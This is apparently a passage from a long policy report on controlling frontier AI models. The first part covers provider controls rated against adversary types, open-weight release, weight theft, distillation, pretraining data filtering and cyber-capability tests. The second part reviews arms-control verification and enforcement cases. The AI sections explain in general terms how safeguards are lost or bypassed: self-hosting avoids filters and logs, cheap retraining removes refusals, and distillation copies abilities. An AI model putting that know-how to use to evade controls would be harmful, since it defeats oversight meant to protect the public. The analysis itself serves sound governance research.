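| The rule names actions that the monitor can see and stop | Harm that depends on the meaning of a message or file | Filters that make mistakes, or stricter rules that also block harmless actions |
| People can analyze the whole mechanism | Software or hardware that is too complex | Tests that find some flaws but can't rule out others |
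| The owner can't alter the hardware | Long, unsupervised physical access | Seals and inspections that may reveal tampering |
| Private keys stay secret | Theft from the issuer, or extraction from a chip | Evidence that doesn't rely on the keys, such as power use or staff reports |
| The manufacturer is honest | A hidden trap door in the chip or its firmware | Independent examination of the design, or monitoring devices from another supplier |
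| The safeguards cover enough chips | Older chips, or chips from manufacturers outside the scheme | Limits on newer chips, plus sales records and customer checks for the others |

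## Controls on a model once someone else runs or alters it

Few AI chips have built-in limits yet, so the main controls on most leading models are in the software of the company that runs them. When a customer sends a request, that software identifies the account, checks its rate limit, runs the model, filters the answer and usually keeps a log. The company can suspend customers who break its rules.

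Account suspension and filtering happen on the provider's machines. Someone who runs their own copy of the model has no account to suspend and can leave the filters out, so the provider can guarantee these controls only while it runs the model itself.

### Twenty controls and whom they stop

In September 2026, Ansari rated 20 controls on running models. Six monitor how people use a model, seven verify what is running or what it did, and seven enforce limits. Fifteen of the controls rely on technology that a major provider such as Google or OpenAI already uses, often for billing or preventing abuse. The other five are less developed. One of them, a mathematical proof that a particular model produced a particular answer, still takes far too much computing for the largest models.

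Ansari then judged each control against 12 kinds of adversary, each defined by one of three levels of capability and one of four roles. A developer trains the model, an operator runs it, a user sends it requests, and a modifier retrains it or builds software around it. The table shows how many of the 20 controls Ansari rated adequate.

| Adversary's capability | Developer | Operator | User | Modifier |
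|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 9 | 13 | 1 |
| Medium | 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| High (state-level) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The controls work best against users with few resources, because providers designed many of them for such users. Only three are adequate against a state-level user: two kinds of usage accounting, and signed records of the tools an AI agent uses. These three record what happened and would not stop a skilled intelligence service from misusing the model.

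Ansari rates none of the 20 controls as adequate against a state-level operator. Seventeen are rated inadequate, mostly because a state can run the model on its own machines, beyond the provider's filters, quotas and logs. The other three, attestation, signed tool records and rate limits, are rated partial. Attestation and signatures rely on keys that a state might steal. Ansari gives rate limits some credit because a state would still need a commercial platform to reach commercial scale. That seems generous, since a state with enough chips wouldn't need the platform.

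The low numbers for developers and modifiers partly reflect the study's scope. Most of these controls operate only when a model is in use, so Ansari marked 45 of the 60 developer ratings and 29 of the 60 modifier ratings "not applicable." Reporting the results of capability tests, which could reveal that retraining had changed a model, is the only control Ansari rated adequate against modifiers at every level. Ansari flags this rating as doubtful, because a modifier could skip the test or submit a different model.

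These ratings are one author's judgments. A second person re-rated how ready seven of the 20 controls were for use, and agreed exactly on five. Nobody re-rated the judgments about adversaries, and some of those are odd. For example, Ansari rates attestation as partial against a low-capability operator but adequate against a medium-capability one, although a stronger opponent should not be easier to stop. The overall pattern is more convincing than any single rating, because it follows from who controls the machine.

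### Safeguards in the weights, the software and the platform

Retraining a model removes some safeguards and leaves others in place, depending on where they are. Ansari distinguishes three layers.

| Where the safeguard is | Example | If a customer retrains the model on the provider's platform | If someone runs their own copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | A trained habit of refusing dangerous requests | Retraining can remove it | Retraining can remove it |
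| The serving software | Required approval before an agent uses a tool | It survives if the provider controls the software | It works only if the new operator installs it |
| The platform | A separate filter, a rate limit or account suspension | It survives | It no longer applies |

Retraining a model can weaken the refusals built into its weights even when the person doing it has no such aim, as Qi and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, showed in 2023. On a provider's platform, a separate filter would still check the retrained model's answers. Ansari's ratings of controls against people who modify a model give no credit for safeguards that survive the change, so they understate how well a provider can protect a model it still runs.

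Outer safeguards also affect comparisons between models. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American government AI institutes tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, in a simulated attack on a company's network. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. But the institutes had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, which are on in the public versions. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Someone looking for help with hacking might therefore get more from Kimi K3, even though it is less capable.

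### Release, theft and copying

A developer gives up control deliberately when it publishes a model's weights. It can later remove the files, but anyone who has downloaded them keeps a working copy. Because the developer can reconsider only before publication, a delay between offering a model online and releasing its weights is valuable. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. The British and American institutes released their first results on July 23, when Moonshot could still have postponed publication. It then published the weights on Hugging Face, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*.

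A thief gets the same files that publication would release, but theft may spread the model less widely because the thief may want to keep the advantage private. Police could in principle seize the stolen copy, but the developer may never learn of the theft, and nobody could prove that the thief had not made another. The developer therefore has to treat the loss as permanent and concentrate on preventing theft.

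Wang and colleagues found little public evidence of how companies protect their model weights. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry guard against opportunistic theft once models can significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. For some more dangerous abilities, it recommends security against well-resourced attackers at about the fourth of RAND's five levels. If AI could automate AI research, companies would also need protection against their own staff, including the chief executive.

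How much security a developer needs depends partly on whether other developers cooperate. Under Anthropic's recommendations, developers bound by a credible, industry-wide safety regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights. This could save them a lot of effort, but they would still have to guard against everyone outside the regime.

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, the rival collects the model's answers and trains its own model to imitate them. The American science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's model Fable, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Distillation requires many answers, so a provider that notices it can limit the copying by suspending the accounts involved. But the provider can't take back the answers already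 collected or control the model trained on them.

The provider's filters may affect what a rival can copy. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so a collection of its models' answers would contain few good examples of hacking. The Decoder suggests that this could explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but lagged at hacking. The explanation is plausible but unproven, since Moonshot may have put less effort into that skill. Even if the filters did hold Kimi K3 back, its successor was much better at hacking three months later.

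### Safeguards meant to survive release

Developers who plan to publish a model can try to make the weights themselves safe. They usually train the finished model to refuse dangerous requests or to suppress its dangerous knowledge. This works poorly once other people have the weights, because they can undo it with a few hundred steps of retraining or fewer. Some researchers have therefore tried to prevent models from learning the dangerous material in the first place.

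In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering out documents on biology relevant to weapons. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9 percent of the training documents. The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics but did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on text about those topics, more than ten times as many as the existing safeguards tested.

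The filtered models also still lacked the dangerous knowledge after retraining on unrelated text, while the same retraining quickly weakened the main alternative to filtering. This durability is useful because businesses often retrain models for innocent reasons. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information that someone supplied with a question, for example through a search tool. Adding another safeguard helped with this, but no combination of safeguards withstood both retraining and supplied information.

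Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the ten thousand steps of retraining would cost less than $100 in computing. That assumes the person has suitable data and knows how to use it.

Their own experiment used models that learn patterns in proteins and can help biologists design new ones. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins, with little effect on other proteins. The effect was stronger in larger models. Retraining on the missing data restored the lost performance and cost $47 to $79 for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters. The tests measured skill at predicting proteins, so they do not show how much filtering the data would hinder someone trying to cause harm.

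Restoring the largest model took roughly three to six times as much computing as restoring one about a fifth its size. If the cost kept rising in proportion to size, restoring a model with 3 trillion parameters would cost tens of thousands of dollars. That would deter a hobbyist but not a government or a rich criminal group. The estimate is very rough because it extends results from small protein models to one a thousand times larger.

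Moonshot has tried a similar approach on a model close to the frontier. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training before its open release. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without these cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81 percent. The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed. But the released version still solved more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3, which solved 33.3 percent, so the improvement between versions was much larger than the reduction from the cuts.

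The effect may be modest partly because Moonshot did not start from scratch. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the new model as built on the same base as Kimi K3, with most of the differences coming from later training, so it may have kept knowledge from before the cuts. Hacking is probably also harder to separate from ordinary programming than dangerous virology is from the rest of biology. Moonshot's scores do not measure how much retraining would be needed to restore the lost skill.

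Maiwald and colleagues also describe a way to confine dangerous knowledge to a small part of a model during training. The developer could then give trusted users the full model and publish a version without that part. Legitimate researchers could keep using the knowledge, though other people could still try to train the published version on it.

### The case for open weights

A ban on publishing weights would avoid an irreversible loss of control, but it would also hinder research. Most researchers can't afford to train a large model, and they learn much more from one whose internals they can examine and change. O'Brien and colleagues published their models so that others could study how filtering training data changes them.

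With open weights, evaluators also don't depend on the company for access. Anyone with enough computing power can test the model for as long as they like and publish what they find. The British and American institutes ran only a limited set of tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted. Evaluators who have the weights can choose their own setup.

Open-weight models also give users some independence. A hospital can run one without sending patients' records to another company, and no provider can suspend its account. Wider access also leaves less power with the few companies that can afford to train leading models. Ansari cites Gomes's argument that restricting open-weight models without also governing hardware merely moves the risk elsewhere.

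Much of the disagreement is about how much danger a release adds beyond that of the models already available. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash solved 85.7 percent of the hacking tasks, so publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro may have added little. But this reasoning has the same weakness as OpenAI's exception for rivals, because many small increases in danger can add up to a large one. Kimi K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks in July 2026, and by early November two open-weight models could solve more than four-fifths.

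Publishing a model's weights seems easy to justify when its dangerous abilities are weak or already widespread, but it is much harder to justify for the first model that could give a small group serious help with a weapon of mass destruction, because nobody could undo the release.

### Hosts, licenses and liability

People who download a large model still need somewhere to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model takes at least 35 chips. Compression can reduce this number, but most users would still need a cloud company. A 6.9-billion-parameter model takes up about 7 gigabytes and fits on many home computers.

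A company that hosts a model for customers can restore the platform layer, no matter who trained it. Google, for example, scans for child sexual abuse material in images that customers send to Anthropic's models through Google's cloud, in addition to Anthropic's own checks. It could do the same for open-weight models. In Ansari's analysis, 10 of the 20 controls could serve as primary tools for such platforms, compared with seven for national regulators and one for voluntary industry schemes.

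Customers can avoid these controls by renting only the chips and installing their own software, or by choosing a less careful host. Sites that distribute weights, such as Hugging Face, can also remove a dangerous model or require users to register before downloading it. Acting quickly could limit the number of copies but would not affect those already downloaded.

Governments could also restrict the data needed to restore a missing ability. Maiwald and colleagues found that training models on some virus families generally did not make them good at predicting others, so withholding the right data could work. Because most of the relevant protein data is already public, restrictions would be more useful for new research than for existing databases.

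Developers can set legal conditions on the use of their weights. Kimi K3 came with a restrictive license, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. A license can influence a company that sells products and wants to avoid a lawsuit, but it has little effect on someone who uses the model anonymously or in a country whose courts won't enforce it.

Liability, the duty to compensate people for harm, has similar limits. It could work well against a business that carelessly adapts an open-weight model and sells it to customers, since the victims would know whom to sue. It is much weaker against an anonymous criminal. Courts could hold the original developer responsible instead, which would encourage careful testing before release. But a developer that had to pay for every misuse might never publish anything, so it would be more reasonable to make developers liable only for dangers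 they should have foreseen.

The EU's threshold for placing duties on people who modify a model is a third of the original training compute. This measures the size of a change, which is a poor guide to its danger. The retraining in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment used about 0.06 percent of the original compute. A regulator could instead attach duties to particular changes, such as restoring an ability the developer had removed, but it would still have to find out who made them.

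### Defenses that work whoever runs the model

Society can also reduce the damage that a misused model causes. Kimi K3 completed the institutes' entire simulated attack in one of ten attempts, but the network had no active defenders, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. The institutes concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone gave it initial access. Better security would make such attacks harder, whether the attacker used a published, stolen or state-built model.

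The most capable models usually remain under a provider's control at first, which gives defenders some time to use them to find and fix software flaws before open-weight models catch up. But the jump in hacking ability from Kimi K3 to Kimi K3.1 Pro took only about three months, and many organizations are slow to install fixes.

Biological defenses generally take longer to build than software fixes. Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying ways AI could help create new weapons, and to send policymakers proposals for detecting and responding to them early. Someone with dangerous instructions would still need laboratory skills and materials, and suppliers of those materials can check suspicious orders. These defenses also depend on cooperation. A software company protects its own customers when it fixes a flaw, but a supplier of genetic material loses business when it turns buyers away,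 so governments may have to require the checks.

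## How arms control treaties detect and answer violations

Nobody can give a government orders the way a government can order a company to check its customers. States write the rules of arms control for themselves. When one of them breaks a rule, the others have to detect the violation and agree on a response, sometimes with the violator voting. States have about a century of experience with this, some of it encouraging.

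### Looking for violations

The usual example of good verification is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, and by 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them. Each side declared how many missiles it had and where they were. Inspectors visited the declared sites and watched the destruction, and both governments used satellites to look for anything the other side had not declared. Anderson and McDonald note in *Deter and Downsize* (2017) that the treaty was the first nuclear arms control treaty with on-site inspections.

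Having several sources of evidence made it harder to lie. A satellite photograph could contradict a false declaration, and an inspector could find out what the photograph showed. The treaty's outright ban on these missiles also helped. After 1991, a single missile was a violation, so nobody had to count them exactly.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, had no inspections. Members promised not to develop or stockpile biological weapons, and a member with a complaint could take it to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government joined and then greatly expanded its secret weapons program. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected the cause within a year, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin,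 admitted the military's responsibility in 1992.

Inspectors would have had a harder job under this convention than under the INF Treaty. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, notes that the convention allows defensive research, which is hard to distinguish from offensive work. A vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory can have much the same equipment. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, expect states to violate the convention but still think it may be valuable for setting a norm.

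Most members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) accounts for the nuclear material they report. Before 1991, inspectors in Iraq checked only what it had declared. In 1990, the agency's head of safeguards called Iraq's cooperation "exemplary" while Iraq was running a secret weapons program, partly at the same research center the inspectors visited. The program came to light after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and had to admit inspectors with much wider powers. Even they missed important parts of it until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995.

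The IAEA has drawn up an Additional Protocol that lets inspectors visit places a state has not declared, but only in states that accept it. The EU's AI Office has similar difficulty detecting models that developers do not declare.

### What else inspectors see

Closer inspections would catch more cheating, but states seldom agree to them. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is because inspections also reveal information an attacker could use. An inspector searching a military base for banned weapons also sees how soldiers guard it and how well equipped they are. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

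In their model, one state is tempted to arm in secret, and a rival offers it concessions for holding back. In each period, secret work costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it doesn't succeed, the rival detects the attempt with probability τ. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, the state keeps the deal when

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

where S is the value of the concessions it would lose and G is what it would gain from new weapons.

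If S is 10, G is 60, k is 1 and λ is 10 percent, the rival has to detect at least 44 percent of attempts in each period. If the state could arm faster, with λ at 15 percent, the rival would have to detect at least 76 percent. A total ban also needs closer monitoring than a generous limit, because a few hidden weapons matter more when the other side has none.

That is the minimum transparency a deal needs. There is also a maximum, because a rival that learns enough about the state's defenses may do better by attacking than by keeping the deal. If inspections reveal that much once they detect 60 percent of attempts, a deal is still possible in the first case but not in the second. The two sides can do without inspections only if satellites and spies already detect enough attempts.

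In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspectors learned nothing except whether a state was cheating, the two sides could always find a deal, however large the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a cheating state would gain no more of a head start than it would have had without a deal. Unlike the inspection game described earlier, Coe and Vaynman's model treats inspections as costless, which seems reasonable when the alternative is an arms race.

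The historical evidence fits the model well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build in an open dockyard, so spies and newspapers could detect one. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, so limiting aircraft would have required inspectors, which Britain did not want. Its navy feared that inspectors would discover how far its stocks of war material had fallen, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard."

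The trade-off had far worse consequences in Iraq. By 1996, Iraq had suspended its weapons programs, but it kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam's palaces and sites of the Special Security Office. That office was responsible for hiding the weapons programs and protecting Saddam. The CIA was supporting his opponents at the time and had placed people in the inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction to mean that Iraq still had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

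Coe and Vaynman argue that thorough enough inspections would have satisfied Washington, and point out that the Iraq Survey Group later searched the whole country. But because the group worked after the invasion, when Saddam's government was gone, its search proves only that a complete search was physically possible, not that he could have survived one.

The negotiators of the INF Treaty found a way to detect violations while protecting military secrets. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then realized that it didn't want Soviet inspectors in its own weapons factories. It settled for access to a single production facility, with a sensor at the exit that could recognize a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. American officials knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but they thought they would detect enough.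 Some proposals for AI treaties are similarly designed to limit what inspectors learn.

### Iklé's question

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought that the experts of his day worried too much about detection. In a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?", he argued that a state planning a violation thinks about how to escape the penalty as well as how to avoid discovery. Good inspections will not deter a state that expects to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the response.

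Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a study for RAND, had examined four reactions to a detected violation:

- World opinion turns against the violator.
- The injured country changes its policy toward the violator.
- The injured country restores the military situation that would have existed without the agreement.
- The injured country takes military and political measures that go further than this.

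According to Roberts, Iklé had little faith in world opinion because people forget quickly. He also expected economic and political sanctions to be hard to sustain, since an injured government often has other plans it doesn't want to risk.

Restoring the military situation after a violation is a poor deterrent. A violator that escapes detection gains an advantage, and one that is caught ends up where it would have been without a treaty. In the inspection game, this would mean a fine of zero, so only certain detection could deter. Iklé described the violator's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even." A response that goes beyond restoration can deter, but it requires the injured country to spend more on defense and risk a faster arms race, so a violator may reasonably doubt that the country will do it.

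Roberts found the world better equipped to respond forty years later, with specialized organizations, more experience of sanctions and a more active Security Council. But by then most treaties had many members, and cheating often threatened only the violator's neighbors. Middle Eastern members of the NPT took little interest in North Korea, and East Asian members took little interest in Iraq. Some allies had also stopped trusting American evidence after Washington failed to convince them of its claim that the Soviet Union had used toxins in Southeast Asia. Roberts added that disputing the evidence can be more convenient than paying for sanctions.

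### Help or punishment

Iklé had a determined violator in mind. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in "On Compliance" (1993) that most violations are not deliberate, because governments usually intend to keep the treaties they sign. Governments often fail to comply because the wording is ambiguous, they lack the money or skill, or the change takes longer than anyone expected. Sanctions don't solve these problems, so the Chayeses recommended clearer rules, regular reporting, technical help and persuasion. Scholars call this the managerial school.

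George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that a high rate of compliance may only mean that treaties demand very little. They judged a treaty's depth by how much it changes what states would have done without it. Suppose two rivals each plan to build 100 missiles. Both would comply with a limit of 100 without enforcement, but the limit would achieve nothing. A limit of 20 would achieve a great deal, but each side would gain more by secretly exceeding it, so deterring violations would require a heavier penalty.

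The Chemical Weapons Convention provides one of the managerial school's best examples. The United States and Russia both missed the April 2012 deadline for destroying their stockpiles, mainly because the work was slow, expensive and dangerous. The other members let them continue under closer reporting. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. Sanctions seem unlikely to have sped up the work, but it is also unclear who could have imposed them on these two countries.

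A later "punitivist" model puts more weight on penalties and on when states apply them. Past cases under the biological, chemical and nuclear treaties suggest that the scale of a violation is one of the main factors in how states respond. After large violations, states tend to follow the procedure set out in the treaty, but they handle small ones through consultation whatever the treaty prescribes. In 2004, for example, South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium. The IAEA's board expressed serious concern but did not report the country to the Security Council, although it had reported Iraq in 1991.

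The response to a violation also depends on who committed it. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) can veto any punishment the Council proposes for themselves or their allies. A treaty between great powers therefore can't rely on the Council to enforce it, and this would include most of the AI agreements that people consider important.

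### Five cases

Historical cases allow a rough test of these ideas. Koch and colleagues studied Germany after the First World War, a Soviet radar, Iraq and North Korea, and discussed Russia and Syria more briefly.

| Case | From suspicion to finding | From finding to response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany and the Versailles Treaty | Allied inspectors were on site and reported violations in the early 1920s | Often quick at first, with threats of occupation; much weaker after inspections ended in 1927 | Hitler renounced the limits in 1935, and the Allies only protested |
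| Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk | Under a year: the US discovered it in 1983 and called it an almost certain violation in January 1984 | Immediate protests, then nearly six years of pressure | The Soviet Union agreed in 1989 to destroy it |
| North Korea and the NPT | About a year: the IAEA noticed discrepancies in 1992 and declared a violation in April 1993 | 18 months to a deal with the US in October 1994 | Withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and a first nuclear test in 2006 |
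| Russia and the INF Treaty | At least a year: the US raised its concerns in 2013 and announced a violation in July 2014 | Five years to US withdrawal in August 2019 | The treaty ended, and Russia kept the missile |
| Syria and the Chemical Weapons Convention | Over two years: chlorine attacks in April 2014, and a UN-backed finding in August 2016 | Six months to a vote on UN sanctions, which Russia and China vetoed | More chemical attacks in 2017 and 2018 |

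In the four later cases, establishing the facts took from a few months to a little over two years. An effective response usually took longer or never came. This supports Iklé, although the dates leave out much secret work done before anyone became suspicious.

Germany had a democratic government for most of the period, but its army did its best to evade the Treaty of Versailles, and much of the public considered the treaty illegitimate. When the Allies discovered a violation, Germany conceded as little as it could. The threat of occupation was the most effective short-term sanction, and Germany complied more when Britain and France acted together. But Britain had some sympathy for German complaints, and the United States never ratified the treaty. By 1927, Britain and France were tired of enforcing it. Clearer wording or technical help would have made little difference, because the German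 army understood the rules and rejected them.

The Krasnoyarsk radar is the only one of the four main cases in which the other side corrected a violation peacefully. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed early-warning radars only at the edge of a country, facing outward. This one was 700 kilometers from the nearest border and faced the wrong way. Soviet leaders knew that the United States would probably see such a large radar, but they expected a response they could tolerate. They said it was for tracking objects in space and offered several compromises. Two American presidents rejected them all and insisted that the Soviets dismantle the radar.

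Koch and colleagues credit American persistence, and think it helped that the treaty had only two parties. America's allies doubted that the violation was serious, so a larger group would probably have given up sooner. But the Soviet Union also had a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted better relations with the West. Even he took more than four years to agree, and the result might have been different under another leader.

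North Korea accepted full IAEA inspections in 1992, and the agency soon found that the country's declaration did not match the evidence. North Korea threatened to leave the NPT, then agreed in 1994 to freeze its plutonium program in return for energy and economic benefits. Roberts reports that the chief American negotiator, Robert Gallucci, credited sanctions with helping to bring about the deal. The deal collapsed in 2002, after the United States learned of a secret uranium enrichment program.

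Koch and colleagues see a cycle of North Korean provocations and American concessions. This seems a little harsh on the 1994 deal, which stopped plutonium production at the country's main site for eight years. A delay that long has some value even if the cheating resumes. Still, neither rewards nor sanctions stopped North Korea from building a bomb.

North Korea also exposed a gap in the NPT, because a member can prepare to build a weapon and then legally withdraw. The Carnegie Endowment's *Strengthening Enforcement* proposed that a state that leaves should remain responsible for its earlier violations and stop using any nuclear equipment it acquired from other countries. These rules would reduce the benefit of leaving, but the Security Council would have to enforce them.

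In Russia's case, inspections under the INF Treaty had ended in 2001, as planned, and the commission for settling disputes did not meet between 2003 and 2016. *After the INF Treaty* (Ryan, 2017) reports that the United States gave Russia details of the banned cruise missile's tests and the companies that built it, but kept its evidence from the public to protect intelligence sources. Russia denied the charge and accused the United States of other violations, including a missile-defense launcher in Romania that Russia said could fire cruise missiles. Ryan thought Russia had definitely violated the treaty, if press reports were accurate, and that the United States had come close to violating it.

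The United States had no attractive response. Acton warned in *How to Respond to Russia's INF Treaty Violation* (2014) that leaving the treaty would do Russia "a big favor," because Russia wanted these missiles and the United States already had similar ones on ships and aircraft. He suggested improving cruise missile defenses in Eastern Europe to make the violation less useful. The Obama administration considered economic and military measures but took none publicly, and the Trump administration withdrew in 2019. Withdrawal was close to Iklé's third reaction and had the weakness he predicted, because both sides were now free to build the missiles but Russia had started years earlier.

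Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, which persuasion alone would probably not have achieved. But it kept using chlorine, which has too many civilian uses to be removed entirely, and it used sarin again in 2017. UN-backed investigators blamed the Syrian government for several attacks. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed both sanctions and an extension of the investigation.

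The United States bombed a Syrian air base in April 2017 and struck again with Britain and France a year later, after another major chemical attack. In June 2018, the convention's members also voted to let its organization, the OPCW, name those responsible for chemical attacks. Russia objected but had no veto there. Moving the decision to a body without vetoes made it possible to publish findings again, but not to impose UN sanctions.

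None of the five cases fits the managerial school well, because the violators mostly broke the rules knowingly. Koch and colleagues think that how much each side has at stake often decides the outcome. Saddam Hussein and North Korea's leaders believed their survival depended on resisting, while the countries trying to enforce the rules had many other concerns and eventually turned to those.

### A penalty that no one could veto

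Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program, and the Security Council lifted its sanctions. Restoring them in the ordinary way would have required nine votes and no veto from Russia or China. The negotiators tried to solve this problem in advance, so the Council's Resolution 2231 included a procedure for restoring sanctions, known as "snapback." *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* (Mishra, 2025) explains the procedure.

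Any participant in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance." The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution continuing sanctions relief, or the old sanctions returned automatically. Any permanent member could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing that resolution, and Russia and China could not use their vetoes to prevent it.

The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, and Iran began to exceed the deal's limits the following year. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and inspectors lost access to them. The power to use snapback, the deal's procedure for restoring UN sanctions, was due to expire that October, so France, Germany and Britain had to use it before then if they were going to use it at all.

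France, Germany and the United Kingdom notified the UN Security Council on August 28, 2025, that Iran was not complying with the 2015 nuclear deal. The Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reports that they offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its inspection obligations and dealt with its highly enriched uranium, but they reached no agreement. On September 19, only four of the Council's 15 members voted to continue sanctions relief, while nine voted against and two abstained. Russia and China tried to delay the process a week later and failed. The sanctions returned on the evening of September 27, 30 days after the notification, as the procedure specified.

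Implementing the sanctions was harder. The European Union announced that it would do so in *Iran* (2025), a statement from its foreign service, the EEAS. Russia and China refused to recognize the committee that oversees the sanctions, because they maintained that the three European countries had no right to use snapback and that the resolution had expired on October 18. As a result, the committee had no chair, and in April 2026 the two countries rejected the candidates for its panel of experts, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

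In September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an extension of the UN expert panel's mandate, although 11 members voted for it, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). The panel had never started work. In a statement that VOA published, the United States accused Russia of breaking the restored sanctions on Iran by sending it attack helicopters in January 2026. If that is true, Russia had a reason to block expert monitoring.

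A penalty that is imposed automatically can still depend on cooperation to enforce it. Snapback took away Russia's and China's power to block the return of UN sanctions on Iran, but countries still had to cooperate to run the sanctions committee, investigate breaches and stop shipments. Willing countries can do some of this work themselves. After a Russian veto ended UN monitoring of sanctions on North Korea in 2024, a group of countries set up their own monitoring team, and France has suggested that a similar team might work for Iran. Such a team can publish its findings, but it can't make Russia or China act on them.

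The sanctions also failed to bring inspectors back. Iran responded to snapback by moving to suspend an inspection arrangement it had just made with the IAEA. Since the 2025 strikes, the agency has been unable to verify what happened to Iran's uranium, including 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, a short step from weapons grade. In September 2026, its board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (Kossaify, 2026). The Council was already deadlocked over Iran. Two months later, inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026).

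It would be unfair to blame snapback alone for this, because the United States and Israel had bombed Iran before the sanctions returned, and they attacked again in February 2026. A country at war also faces a severe trade-off between transparency and security. An inspector who reported where the uranium was would be telling Iran's enemies what to bomb. In June 2026, after Iran and the United States signed a preliminary peace deal, the IAEA's chief said that Iran's promise not to build a weapon would need "very strong" verification (Al-Monitor, *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification*, 2026). Iran is likely to accept such verification only if it believes the attacks are over.

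Snapback restored all the UN sanctions at once, so the Europeans could not start with a mild penalty and increase it. The threat gave them some leverage in August, but once they carried it out, they had no further UN sanctions to threaten.

### Which treaties there are to study

Counts of past successes and failures are misleading in both directions when used to predict how a new treaty would do. Koch and colleagues chose cases in which someone had cheated, and concede that critics might call their sample skewed. Their institute is also skeptical of arms control. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argued that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. The Krasnoyarsk case is a clear exception.

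Overall compliance rates have the opposite bias, because states mostly sign treaties they are willing to keep. Suppose that 100 pairs of rivals could limit some weapon, and 20 of them sign a treaty. If 95 percent of those 20 comply, but only 30 percent of the other 80 would have complied if they had signed, the rate for all 100 would be 43 percent. A government that used the 95 percent to predict how the reluctant states would behave would greatly overestimate their compliance.

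States also choose to limit weapons that are easy to monitor. They limited battleships and missile silos, which others could see from a distance, long before they accepted inspections of anything small enough to hide indoors. The good record of those early treaties is therefore weak evidence of how well states would have kept a limit on something less visible.

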